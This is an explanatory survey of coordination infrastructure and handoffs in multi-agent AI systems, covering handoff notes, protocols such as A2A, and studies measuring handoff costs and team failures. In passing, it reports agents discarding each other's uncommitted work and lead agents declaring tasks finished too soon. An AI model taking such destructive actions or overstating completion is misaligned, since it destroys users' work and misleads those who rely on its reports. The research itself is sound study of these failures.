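# Coordination infrastructure and handoff reliability in multi-agent AI deployments

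## How AI agents share work, and what they must agree on

In a multi-agent AI deployment, several AI agents work on one job and pass parts of it among themselves. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a terminal, a browser or a database. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines agents more briefly as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". On each turn of the loop, the model reads what it has gathered so far, chooses an action such as a search or a command, and receives the result. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents, unlike traditional software, can also adapt to incomplete instructions. This makes them useful, but two agents with the same incomplete instruction may fill its gaps in different ways.

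Developers divide a job among agents so that several parts can be done at once and each agent can have instructions written for its own task, such as reviewing code. Each agent also has its own context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. Dividing the job creates extra work, because the separate parts must be made to fit together.

### Four arrangements

In one common design, an orchestrator (an agent or program) divides the task, assigns the parts and collects the results. Anthropic built the Research feature of its assistant Claude this way. A lead agent reads the user's question, plans the research and creates subagents that search in parallel. It then combines their findings and decides whether to create more subagents. In the version Anthropic described in June 2025, the subagents could not coordinate with one another and the lead agent could not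 steer them while they worked, so they depended heavily on their opening instructions. Some early instructions were as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", which led one subagent to investigate the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. Anthropic concluded that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task.

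A pipeline replaces the orchestrator's choices with a fixed sequence of stages. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes one in which more than 100 specialised agents search code for security flaws in five stages. The first stage prepares the code and maps where an attacker could get in. Auditor agents then scan the code and list suspected flaws with evidence, and a separate group of agents argues for and against each one. The fourth stage merges duplicates, and the last tries to prove each flaw by constructing an input that triggers it. In May 2026, Microsoft's security engineers were using the system and a small set of customers was testing it. The agents need not negotiate the order of work because the developers have set it, but each stage still depends on the form of the previous stage's output.

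Agents can also work as peers on a shared project. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature of its programming tool, Claude Code, called "agent teams", which users must switch on. A team has a lead that creates tasks, but its members also pick up unassigned tasks from a shared list and message each other directly. Carlini's research prototype, described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, used no orchestrator. Its 16 agents worked on one codebase, and each chose its own next problem.

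The last arrangement connects agents from different organisations, where no single developer writes the instructions for both sides. Huawei's phone assistant, Celia, can hand a long-running task to an agent inside an app through A2A (Agent2Agent), an open standard for messages between agents. Tencent's WeChat is among the first major apps to connect with phone assistants this way, which lets a user start a WeChat call by asking the assistant. These details come from the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). The foundation hosts the standard, so it has an interest in reporting its success.

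### A running example: one change, three agents

Suppose an online shop stores one delivery address for each customer and wants to allow several. A server agent changes the database and the program that reads from it. A page agent changes the web page where customers enter and choose their addresses. A release agent reviews both changes and puts them on the live site. All three work for the same company, and none of them starts with the others' history.

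A much larger project had a similar shape. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, recounts how he used agents to move Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. In a trial on three files, one agent wrote the new version of each file, two more looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. When all the work was ready, Sumner himself merged it into the main code. (Anthropic owns Bun and makes the model that he used.)

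The shop's three agents must agree on what they hand off, who is responsible, who acts when, who may change what, and what counts as finished.

When the server agent completes its part, it makes a handoff, which transfers unfinished work, or responsibility for that work, to another agent or to a person. The agent that hands over is the predecessor, and the agent that takes over is the successor. The successor seldom receives the predecessor's full history, so it works from a handoff note, a text or record that stands in for that history. For example, suppose the server agent found old customer records with no country in them and decided to treat those customers as domestic. If the note omits this decision, the release agent can't tell whether the code that fills in a country is deliberate or a mistake.

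Such omissions happen easily because agents often start with little context. A new member of a Claude Code team receives the project's standing instructions and a prompt from the lead, but none of the lead's conversation. Carlini started every agent in a fresh environment with no memory of earlier sessions, so he told the agents to keep extensive progress files for whichever agent came next. A fuller note is not always better, because what belongs in it depends on whether the next agent will continue the work or check it. Sumner gave his reviewing agents the changed lines but none of the author's reasoning, because he thought that authors, human or AI, are biased towards getting their own code accepted. In an improvised handoff, the predecessor decides the note's content and form at the moment of passing on the work.

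Agents must also agree on who is responsible for each task. For example, somebody has to convert the shop's existing addresses to the new format. The server agent may regard the conversion as part of the release, while the release agent assumes that the server agent has already done it. The agents can prevent this misunderstanding with a commitment, which is a promise to act in a certain way that other agents rely on when making their own plans. If the server agent promises in the morning to convert the records by noon, the release agent can schedule the release for the afternoon and check the records first. If the same promise arrives at five minutes to noon, it is a late commitment, made too close to the action for other agents to check it or adjust to it.

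Responsibility also includes the authority to approve. Suppose the shop's database administrator must agree before anyone touches customer records. Until then, the missing approval is a blocker, an unmet condition that forbids an action. If the page agent tells the server agent that the administrator has agreed, the server agent has to decide whether that report is enough. The report is not enough in Claude Code teams. According to Anthropic, one agent cannot consent on the user's behalf, and in automatic mode the tool treats an approval relayed by another agent as untrusted.

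The server change has to go live first because the new page requests a list of addresses that only the new server program can supply. Claude Code teams handle such cases by recording which tasks depend on which, and no agent can claim a task until the tasks it depends on are marked complete. A lock, which reserves an item for one agent at a time, stops two agents from claiming the same task at once. But Anthropic warns that agents sometimes fail to mark a finished task as complete, which leaves the tasks that depend on it blocked.

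Agents that work at different times or on different tasks may still read or change the same material, so who has permission to change it is a separate question. Shared state is data or resources that more than one agent can read or change. In the shop, one example is a settings file that both the server and the page rely on. The page agent opens the file at 10:00, and the server agent saves a correction at 10:05. At 10:10 the page agent saves its own copy, made from the older version, and overwrites the correction. The page agent acted on stale information, which is information that was true when the agent read it but had changed by the time the agent acted.

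Practitioners have repeatedly seen agents interfere with each other's work. When Carlini's 16 agents tried to get their compiler to build the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, even though each agent had locked its task before starting. Carlini solved this by having an established compiler build most of the kernel and leaving only a random selection of files to the new one, so that different agents met different bugs. Sumner's agents shared a single working copy of the code, and about two minutes into the full run one of them ran a command that set aside every uncommitted change. Another agent restored the changes, but an agent then ran a command that discards uncommitted work. Sumner responded by forbidding all such commands.

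Finally, the agents may disagree about when the job is done. The server agent can stop when its tests pass and the page agent when the page displays correctly, while a customer may still be unable to order to a second address. Carlini cautions that it is easy to assume the job is finished when tests pass, though it rarely is. Anthropic lets developers attach a check that runs whenever an agent marks a task complete and can reject the mark. It also warns that a lead agent may declare its team finished too soon. Sumner required the whole test suite to pass on every platform before merging, and he confirmed by hand that no tests had been skipped. He did not consider the merged code ready for release, and the rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed.

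### Interfaces, protocols and infrastructure

Agents can settle these matters again for every job, or someone can settle them once by defining an interface, the agreed form in which one agent's output becomes another's input. The shop's interface might specify that the server returns a list of addresses, each with fields named exactly "street", "town", "postcode" and "country". The page agent can then build its page before the server agent has written any code.

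A protocol is the agreed set of rules for which messages agents may send, in what order, and what each message obliges them to do. For example, a protocol could require the server agent to announce any change to the address format and wait for the page agent to acknowledge it before making the change. The page agent would then have to use the new format. An interface alone would specify the format but not how agents may change it.

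Coordination infrastructure, the wider term, means the shared interfaces, protocols, records and services that exist before a joint task begins. Sumner's ban on certain commands helped one project as soon as he wrote it, but it becomes infrastructure only if the next project starts with it in place. This definition is narrower than Chan and colleagues' "agent infrastructure", which covers all "technical systems and shared protocols external to agents" that shape how agents interact with their surroundings, including means of identifying an agent's owner. Their comparison with road traffic still applies. Training a model improves the agent, as driver training improves the driver, but even excellent drivers need traffic lights and roundabouts to govern who goes first where they meet.

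Chan and colleagues also observe that some infrastructure is useful to whoever installs it, such as a mechanism for undoing an agent's actions, while a communication protocol helps only if both parties use the same one. A manager can impose a protocol within one company, but adoption between companies is harder. Two open standards now address parts of the problem. According to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), A2A covers communication between agents across organisational boundaries, and MCP, the Model Context Protocol, connects agents to tools and data.

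### Coordination without conflict

All the failures in the shop occurred among agents with the same goal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls this miscoordination and uses *conflict* for failures of cooperation between agents whose goals differ. Private information can cause either. In the shop, the server agent had information about the missing countries that the page agent lacked, and a better note would have supplied it. But a seller's agent that has its owner's lowest acceptable price has a reason to withhold it from the buyer's agent, and a better note format would not remove that reason.

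In handoffs and shared work, conflicts of interest matter mainly when delay creates them. Suppose a company has one test server, and two of its agents each need it to finish their work by evening. In the morning they can take turns without putting either deadline at risk. By late afternoon, every minute that one agent holds the server threatens the other's deadline, and each now has a reason to hold on to it, even though both still serve the same company.

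### The claim

The claim to be tested is that when agents and developers improvise handoffs and commit late, the necessary interfaces and protocols don't get built. The argument is that if the release agent manages to work from a free-form note, nobody has a pressing reason to standardize the format, and the next agent to hand off work invents another. Each time, the receiving agent has to reconstruct what the note left out, but the extra work in any single handoff may be too small to justify building anything. Late commitment adds to the problem because there is never a stable agreement that anyone could write down for later use. When the server agent settles the address format an hour before release, for example, the page agent has already had to guess it.

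To support the claim that improvisation keeps people from building an alternative, evidence would have to show two things. First, with the same models and the same task, agents do worse under improvised handoffs or late commitments than under arrangements fixed earlier. Second, those who improvise continue to do so after failures have revealed what is missing. The first finding alone would show only that improvisation hurts performance.

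The claim would be weaker if capable agents recovered from a free-form note everything a fixed form would have carried, because the interface would then have been unnecessary. It would also be weaker if developers regularly discovered which rule they need through agents' improvisation. The causation may also be reversed, and agents may improvise because nobody has built an interface, for example because it is expensive or because it is nobody's job.

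The cases so far give mixed support for the claim. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, engineers in supply chains and finance had to write custom code for each pairing of agents built on different frameworks, and they started over with every new vendor. This is the repeated work that the claim predicts. Yet Google launched A2A in April 2025, its first stable version followed in March 2026, and more than 150 organisations now back it, though backing a standard doesn't mean using it. Sumner prepared a written guide to the translation, a table of how long each piece of data should stay in memory, and the three-file trial, but he wrote no rule about the shared working copy until his agents collided in it. He could add the rule because he controlled every agent's instructions, which no single developer can do for Celia and WeChat.

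## What a handoff costs, and when dividing the work pays

Developers can avoid handoffs by giving the whole job to one agent. That agent has every earlier step in its context, so no information is lost between agents. But the context grows with every step, and many AI models make more mistakes as it does. A fresh agent starts with a short context, but it has only a note about the earlier work. Dividing the job is therefore worthwhile when it avoids more mistakes than the handoffs introduce, and a better interface can make it worthwhile by reducing the mistakes from each handoff.

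### The attention tax and the handoff tax

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, put this trade-off into a mathematical model. They treat a job as a chain of steps, each a single call to an AI model, and they make four assumptions:

- The job succeeds only if every step succeeds. For a given context length and thinking budget, steps fail independently of one another.
- A step's chance of failure never falls as the context grows.
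- Every step adds the same amount of text. A single agent carries all of it, while a successor starts from the task description and its predecessor's note.
- Apart from being shorter, a note is never better than the full history. Every handoff in a job costs the same.

Independence is probably the least realistic of these, because failures cluster on the harder jobs. Anchan and Sen acknowledge that ignoring this clustering makes a single agent look worse than it is.

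They measure failure in log-loss. If a step fails with probability *p*, its log-loss is −ln(1 − *p*), so a 1% risk of failure is a log-loss of about 0.01. This unit is convenient because log-losses add across successive steps, while success probabilities multiply. A job with a total log-loss of *G* succeeds with probability e^(−*G*).

To see how they define the handoff tax, imagine that an agent has finished twelve steps and five remain. The five steps have one log-loss if the agent continues with its full history, and another if a fresh agent does them from a note. The difference between the two mixes two effects, since the fresh agent lacks information but also benefits from a shorter context. Anchan and Sen separate them by adding the benefit back:

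handoff tax = (log-loss from the note − log-loss from the full history) + log-loss saved by the shorter context

They estimate the last term separately, from the rate at which failures rise with context length. The tax can be positive even if a successor does exactly as well from the note as it would have from the full history, because the missing information can cancel the advantage of a fresh start.

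The attention tax is the extra log-loss that a single agent incurs at a step because its context is longer than a fresh agent's would be. Dividing the work is worthwhile when the attention tax it avoids exceeds the handoff taxes it adds. If an AI model is equally accurate at every context length, there is no attention tax, and one agent always does at least as well as several. If accuracy falls as the context grows, even a small decline can justify dividing a long enough job, provided that the attention tax a fresh agent avoids over its whole run is larger than one handoff tax.

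This partly explains a dispute among theorists. Tran and Kiela proved that a single agent does at least as well as several agents with the same budget, but their proof assumes that the agent uses a long context as effectively as a short one. Anchan and Sen reach the same conclusion when they make that assumption and the opposite conclusion when they drop it.

### An invented example

Suppose a job has 40 steps and the log-loss at step *i*, counting from 0, is 0.002 + 0.0005*i*. These numbers are made up, and the example assumes for simplicity that the handoff note adds nothing to the second agent's context. If one agent does the whole job, its log-losses add up to 0.47, which gives it a 62.5% chance of success. If two agents do 20 steps each, the log-loss restarts at 0.002 for the second agent. Each half then totals 0.135 and the whole job 0.27, for a 76.3% chance of success before the handoff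 tax. Dividing the job therefore improves the odds only if the tax is below 0.20, which corresponds to a risk of about 18% that the handoff ruins the job.

Using more agents helps only if the handoff tax is low enough. Four agents of ten steps each have a total log-loss of only 0.17 before the tax, which applies three times. At 0.10 per handoff, their total rises to 0.47, no better than one agent, while the total for two agents is 0.37. For long jobs where log-loss rises linearly, as it does here, Anchan and Sen calculate that the best number of steps per agent is roughly √(2*h*/*d*), where *h* is the handoff tax and *d* is the increase in log-loss per step. With *h* = 0.10 and *d* = 0.0005, that is 20 steps.

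Very long jobs can tolerate almost no loss at each handoff. If a million agents did one step each, a loss of just 0.00001 per handoff would cut the chance of success to about 1 in 22,000. Anchan and Sen point out that when Meyerson and colleagues completed a million-step Towers of Hanoi puzzle without an error, they passed on the exact position of every disk instead of a summary. The result strongly supports using a fixed interface when a job's complete state fits in a few lines, but most shared work, such as the shop's new address system, can't be written down so completely.

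### A test on account ledgers

Anchan and Sen tested their predictions with gpt-oss-20b, a small model from OpenAI. The model had to keep an exact running balance through a list of transactions. Some transactions released held money or reversed a payment, and identified the earlier transaction only by its number, so the agent had to find the amount in its history or in a note. In the divided version, each agent handled five transactions and then wrote a note for the next agent.

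The single agent's failure rate per step rose from 2.7% when its context was below 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to 71% above 36,000. Anchan and Sen used this increase and separate handoff trials to predict that dividing the work would start to give better results at 10 transactions. They then tested the single agent and the divided system on 100 ledgers at each of three lengths. With 20 transactions, the single agent got the final balance right on 49% of ledgers and the divided system on 64%. With 50 transactions the figures were 4% and 18%, and with 100 they were 0% and 10%.

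The predicted winner won each time, but the test had several weaknesses. No ledger had fewer than 20 transactions, so the runs didn't test whether the single agent wins below the break-even point. The estimated handoff tax was 0.036, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.18, so the data can't show that the tax was above zero. Anchan and Sen also chose their analysis method after finishing the runs. The divided system had extra tokens for its notes, and at 20 transactions it wrote about twice as much text as the single agent.

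The instructions also fixed the content of each handoff note, which had to state the balance, every open hold, and the number and amount of each of the last twelve transactions. No release or reversal referred back more than twelve steps, so the note covered everything a successor would need. A well-designed note should keep the loss from a handoff small, as it was here. But the experiment didn't compare these notes with ones whose content the agents chose, so it can't show how much of that result is due to the design.

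Long context caused a different problem in an earlier pilot with the same AI model, in which Anchan and Sen put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose before arithmetic questions. Wrong answers stayed between 3.5% and 6% at every length, but the share of responses without the required final line rose from zero to 25.5% (51 responses) at the greatest length. The number was still correct in 47 of those 51, but a program that required the line would have rejected them all. An interface can therefore fail because the agent handing over the work no longer follows an instruction it received long before, even when the work is sound.

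### The break-even in money and time

Log-loss doesn't measure what each arrangement costs to run. In *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend*, Zettl and Gosmar (2026) measured cost and time with two current models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, whose tokens cost one fortieth as much. They used 135 programming tasks from two public benchmarks. Of these tasks, 50 required the model to write a single function, and the other 85 required a class, which is a set of functions that share data. They ran every task three times under each of six arrangements, for a total of 2,430 runs.

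Three arrangements used a single agent to write the code. One made a single call to Opus, another made a single call to Haiku, and the third used a router, in which Haiku first judged which of the two models should do the task. The other three arrangements were pipelines of a planner, a coder and a reviewer. In the first pipeline, Opus filled all three roles and a program passed the text directly between them. The second also used Opus for every role but passed the text through the Open Floor Protocol, an open standard for conversations among agents. The third used the same protocol but gave the planning and reviewing to Haiku.

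| Arrangement | Functions solved | Classes solved | Cost per solved class | Median time per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call to Opus | 100% | 90.2% | 2.9 cents | 8.4 s |
| One call to Haiku | 98.7% | 52.5% | 0.2 cents | 6.4 s |
| Router | 98.7% | 55.3% | 0.9 cents | 7.7 s |
| Opus pipeline, direct | 100% | 89.4% | 8.8 cents | 26.2 s |
| Opus pipeline, protocol | 100% | 87.8% | 9.0 cents | 26.6 s |
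| Mixed pipeline, protocol | 100% | 77.3% | 4.3 cents | 20.8 s |

Across all tasks, the Opus pipeline with the protocol cost 3.22 times as much as one call to Opus and took 3.24 times as long, without solving more. The protocol itself accounted for almost none of this. It added a median of 7.2 milliseconds per handoff, or 0.11% of the pipeline's running time. The expense came from reading and writing the material again at each stage, as the pipeline took in nearly five times as many tokens as the single call and wrote nearly three times as many. Developers who avoid a standard protocol because it might slow their agents down therefore have little reason to, at least on this evidence. But all the agents ran on one computer, without encryption or identity checks, and the measurement excludes the human work of building and adopting a protocol. (Both authors are members of a group at the Linux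 Foundation, which also houses the protocol.)

Giving two roles to Haiku cut the pipeline's cost to 39% of the all-Opus version's, but it also lowered the share of runs solved by 6.7 percentage points. Compared with a single call to Opus, the mixed pipeline still cost 27% more and took 2.6 times as long, and its share of runs solved was 8.1 points lower.

Zettl and Gosmar had worked out when such a mixture ought to save money. Let *α* be the pipeline's output in tokens divided by the single call's, *f* the share of that output written by the cheap model, and *r* the cheap model's price as a fraction of the expensive one's. If output dominates the bill, the pipeline is cheaper when

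*f* > (*α* − 1) / (*α*(1 − *r*)).

The all-Opus pipeline had an *α* of 2.95, and *r* was 0.025, so the cheap model needed to write at least 68% of the output. Haiku wrote 74%, but it reasoned at greater length than Opus had in the same roles, which raised *α* to 4.10 and the share required by the formula to about 78%. A developer can't safely use the volume from one combination of models to predict the cost of another.

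Choosing a model for each whole task looked more promising than choosing one for each role. A router that always picked the better model for each task would solve 94.3% of runs with single calls and no handoff, at half of Opus's cost per solved task. The actual router solved only 71.4% because it sent Haiku too many tasks that Haiku couldn't do.

Dividing the work had little chance to help on these tasks because the description of a class averaged under 900 tokens, which a single agent could attend to with little difficulty. The benchmarks were probably also in the models' training data. The results are good evidence against splitting short, self-contained programming tasks among a planner, a coder and a reviewer, but they don't cover jobs that run for hours or fill a context window.

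### Which tasks gain from several agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on a wider range of tasks. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without checking them. Centralised teams had an orchestrator, decentralised teams debated as peers, and hybrid teams combined an orchestrator with messages between peers. The researchers kept the instructions, tools and total computing budget the same, and ran 260 combinations of AI model, team and benchmark.

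Teams helped most in financial analysis, where all four kinds beat the single agent and centralised teams raised the average score by 81%, from 0.349 to 0.631. The agents in a team could research different aspects of a company at the same time, whereas a single agent had to research them one after another and ran out of steps before it got far. Teams fell furthest behind the single agent in planning in the game Minecraft, where they scored 39% to 70% lower. A single agent could look up the recipe for a wall, place the stone and craft the wall in three moves. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to do the crafting. The first two agents used up the budget on unnecessary messages.

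The other benchmarks fell in between. On web research, decentralised teams gained 9% but independent teams lost 35%. Results on office tasks changed little, ranging from an 11% loss to a 6% gain. At fixing software faults, every kind of team did 2% to 15% worse than one agent. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, however, reports a loss of nearly half when two coding agents share the work.

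Kim and colleagues found that a single agent's score was the best guide to whether a team would help. Where one agent already solved more than about 45% of tasks, adding agents tended to make things worse. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), reports that this threshold correctly predicted the effect of adding agents in 94% of cases on two benchmarks. It calls the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. That caution is sensible, because the full statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in scores and each of the two benchmarks had only 20 tasks per combination.

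Kim and colleagues also write that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. These numbers estimate the extra computation that coordination failures cause. The teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's rate, so the numbers are a weaker argument for having an orchestrator check the work than they seem.

Because the budget was fixed, each member of a team could take fewer steps than an agent working alone, so some of the losses might shrink with a larger budget. The models tested, from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also no longer the strongest available. If the threshold holds for newer models, one agent will now be enough for more tasks, but newer models might also waste less effort on coordination.

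Even where a team of agents helps, enlarging it eventually becomes wasteful. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent on app-development tasks was lowest with about eight agents. Beyond that, both total and per-agent use rose. These figures measure how much text the agents processed, not whether they built better apps.

### What goes wrong inside a team

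Scores alone don't show why teams fail. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked for reasons in traces, the full records of what the agents wrote and did. Six experts each spent over 20 hours reading 150 traces from five frameworks, which are software packages for building teams of agents. They started without a list of expected failures, labelled whatever went wrong, compared the labels across systems, and continued until new traces showed no new kinds of failure.

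Three annotators then tested the definitions by labelling five traces independently, discussing their disagreements and revising the list. After three rounds, covering 15 traces, they had 14 types of failure and an agreement of 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The high figure shows that people who have worked on the definitions together can apply them consistently, but it is weaker evidence that outsiders could. The researchers used OpenAI's o1 to label the full collection of 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. Its agreement with the human experts was 0.77 on the same scale, and it found about 77% of the failures they had marked.

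If the published shares are added up, about 44% of the labelled failures concerned the system's design, such as repeating finished steps or not recognising when to stop. Inadequate checking accounted for about 24%, and misalignment between agents for the remaining 32%. The largest type of misalignment, at 13.2% of all failures, is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action, which could equally happen to an agent working alone. Without it, misalignment accounts for about 19%. Going ahead on a wrong assumption instead of asking accounted for 6.8% of all failures, ignoring another agent's input for 1.9%, and withholding important information for less than 1%.

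In one case of withheld information, an agent controlling a phone app did not tell its supervisor what format a username had to have. The supervisor didn't ask, and the login failed repeatedly. Cemri and colleagues doubt that standard message formats such as MCP and A2A would solve such problems, because they occurred between agents in the same framework that could already communicate in ordinary language. They think agents need to get better at judging what others need to know. That may be true, but ordinary language lets the sender decide what to include. A form with a required field for the username format might have prevented this failure even if the agent's judgement were no better.

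A label records that a pattern appeared in a trace, but doesn't prove that the pattern caused the failure, since the job might have failed without it. Cemri and colleagues note that the same symptom, such as missing information, can have several origins. The AI models are also old, mainly GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with some even weaker ones, so the shares may be quite different today.

The researchers got better evidence about causes by making two changes to the rules of cooperation in ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company, while keeping the underlying AI model the same. One of its agents had been ending discussions without the agreement of the agent playing the chief executive. Giving the chief executive the final say contributed to a 9.4% increase in successful tasks. Adding a check of the finished program against the original goal produced an improvement of 15.6%.

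## Passing on knowledge: what a handoff note keeps and loses

In their ledger test, Anchan and Sen could specify exactly what the handoff note should contain because they knew which facts the next agent would need. Most jobs come with no such list, so whoever writes the note has to choose what to include, and the next agent has to work without the rest.

Suppose the shop's server agent stops halfway through changing the database. It has read the code, edited two files and run the tests. One test failed, and the agent suspects that the test is out of date. Any successor can find the edits in the files, and the commands and test results are in the agent's trace, but the suspicion may exist only in the agent's reasoning. The agent, or a program, selects from all this to write a note. The successor reads the note and the files, and has to rediscover whatever is missing by rereading code, rerunning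 tests or repeating an attempt that already failed.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build AI agents, distinguishes three causes of error, only one of which is a failure to pass on information. In a "hand-off loss", the orchestrator had a fact but told no subagent. In an "elicitation gap", the orchestrator never obtained the fact. In an "implementation error", the subagent received the fact and still got the work wrong. A better note format can prevent hand-off losses, but not elicitation gaps.

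### Four ways to hand over the same work

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much a successor has to rediscover. They gave Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults for agents to repair. In each task, they interrupted the model after its first edit to the source code and again after the first test or other check that followed. In 31 tasks, the model also made an edit after a failed check, which gave them a third interruption point and brought the total to 181.

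At each point they froze the files and started a successor four times, with a different handoff each time:

- **Files only.** The successor received the original task and the partly changed code.
- **Full trace.** It also received the log of the predecessor's commands, edits and results.
- **Free summary.** In place of the log, it received prose notes that the predecessor's model had written from the log.
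- **Structured note.** In place of the log, it received a record with fixed fields.

Qwen itself, Google's Gemma and Mistral's Devstral served as successors. Each took over 724 times, with instructions to treat the handoff as history to verify rather than accept as true. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the median number of events, meaning the successor's actions and their results.

| Handoff | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
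|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4%, 99 events | 42.5%, 49 events | 34.3%, 175 events |
| Full trace | 52.5%, 41 events | 49.2%, 21 events | 49.2%, 73 events |
| Free summary | 51.4%, 53 events | 44.2%, 33 events | 43.6%, 123 events |
| Structured note | 50.8%, 55 events | 43.6%, 39 events | 44.8%, 125 events |

Compared with files only, the other three forms cut the median number of events by 20% to 59%, and the number of tokens the successor read over the whole takeover by 42% to 63%. The full trace made the first prompt about twelve times as long, at a median of 87,000 characters, but still saved tokens overall because the successor needed far fewer exploratory steps. Successors with only the files were at the greatest disadvantage after a failed check, because the code doesn't show what the predecessor tested, what failed or why it made its last edit.

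The gains in solved tasks were smaller and less even. The full trace raised the share of tasks solved by 6 to 15 percentage points for all three successors. The two kinds of note clearly helped only Devstral, while the gains for Qwen and Gemma could be due to chance.

Much of the benefit to Devstral came from protecting finished work. At 61 of the interruption points, the predecessor's code already passed the official tests. Going by the published percentages, Devstral spoiled 14 of these repairs when given only the files, and one when given a free summary. The difference of 13 accounts for most of the 17 extra tasks it solved with the summary. At the 110 points where the job was unfinished and the predecessor had broken nothing, even the best form of handoff led to a solution only 24% to 28% of the time.

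The savings in effort appear reliable. They reappeared when KC and Budathoki repeated 40 of the Qwen takeovers three times, and the full trace also reduced events in all nine pairings when each of the three models served as predecessor. But the figures exclude the effort of writing the notes, and the three models are far from the strongest available.

### What the structured note contained

The structured note had fourteen fields, and a program filled half of them without any judgement by a model:

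- **From the program:** whether the code had changed; which source files had changed; other files left behind; the outcome of checks since the latest change; the last command used for a check; the evidence from that check; and a label for the state of the work, such as "unresolved; needs completion".
- **From the predecessor's model:** its understanding of the problem; work completed; evidence observed; failures or errors observed; remaining uncertainty; what might need undoing; and the recommended next action.

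These fields did not make the note consistently better than a free summary. With the structured note, Qwen and Gemma solved slightly fewer tasks, Devstral solved slightly more, and all three successors needed a few more events. In one case, the successor solved the task only with the structured note, because that note identified the bug, the relevant test and the doubtful part of the predecessor's repair. In another, the successor succeeded with either the full trace or the free summary but failed with the structured note, because the note left unclear whether the predecessor's checks had passed.

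This comparison nearly tests the claim about improvised handoffs, since it compares free text with a fixed form using the same models and the same half-finished work. The result is evidence against the idea that agents lose much by lacking a standard form. But the free-text summaries weren't fully improvised, because the researchers required one at every interruption and its writer had the whole log to work from. An agent that improvises may stop without leaving a note, and its successor then has only the files, the condition that took the most effort in the study.

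### Knowledge that no single agent has yet

KC and Budathoki could not observe what a predecessor had understood, so when a note lacked a fact, the predecessor might have left it out or never learned it. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, removed this ambiguity with 56 small text games, called worlds, whose hidden rules form a short list of facts.

In one world, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials by being off, dim, bright or blinking. One button starts a timed operation. The other completes it, but only if the dials are set correctly and the player has made one further move first. If the player takes three moves without completing the operation, the game stops. The player has to work all of this out by watching the lamps and seeing when the game ends.

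A player can earn up to five marks in each play-through, or "life". Each new life changes the layout and starting values but keeps the rules, so a memorised list of moves is useless. Each world also has a designer's note that states its rules in at most 300 characters. Each of the six AI models in the study averaged at least 4.6 marks with that note and no more than 2.2 with no information. A 300-character note can therefore hold what a player needs, and the models can act on it.

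Liu compared four ways of carrying knowledge through eight lives:

- **Memory.** One agent plays all eight lives and keeps its whole history.
- **Record relay.** Eight agents play one life each. Each receives the complete record of screens and actions from all earlier lives.
- **Compaction relay.** Eight agents play one life each and start from a 300-character note. When an agent writes the next note, it can read the complete record of every earlier life.
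- **Relay.** Eight agents play one life each and start from a 300-character note. Each writes the next note from the one it received and its own single life.

The handoff loss is the Memory score minus the Relay score, averaged over lives five to eight. All six models showed a loss, equal to between 19% and 48% of what the Memory agent had learned. By the eighth life, the chain of agents had reached the level a single agent with its full history reached after about four lives. For the two models with the slowest chains, the single agent reached that level after two and a half to three lives.

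Because each condition in the list differs from the next in one respect, the loss splits exactly into three parts:

Memory − Relay = (Memory − Record relay) + (Record relay − Compaction relay) + (Compaction relay − Relay)

The first bracket is the effect of changing the agent, since both sides have every screen and action. The second is the effect of compressing the record once to 300 characters, and the third is the effect of compressing it repeatedly, with each note written from the previous one. Liu measured all three effects for three OpenAI models, using the ten worlds where each model's loss was largest. The table gives the results in marks.

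| Model | Total loss | Change of agent | One compression | Repeated compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.31 | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.59 | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.03 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

A fresh agent with the complete record did about as well as the original agent, and slightly better in Astra's case. Writing each note from the full record recovered 70% of the loss for Sol and 82% for Astra, without making the notes longer. It recovered only 40% for Terra, the weakest of the three, because Terra was also worse at summarising a full record.

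Other causes had larger effects than the 18% left over from Astra's 82% suggests, because the negative figure for changing the agent offsets most of the loss from compressing once. Choosing the worlds with the largest measured loss also tends to exaggerate that loss. Across all 56 worlds, the full record recovered 0.39 of Sol's 0.64 marks, or about 61%, which is probably the safer estimate.

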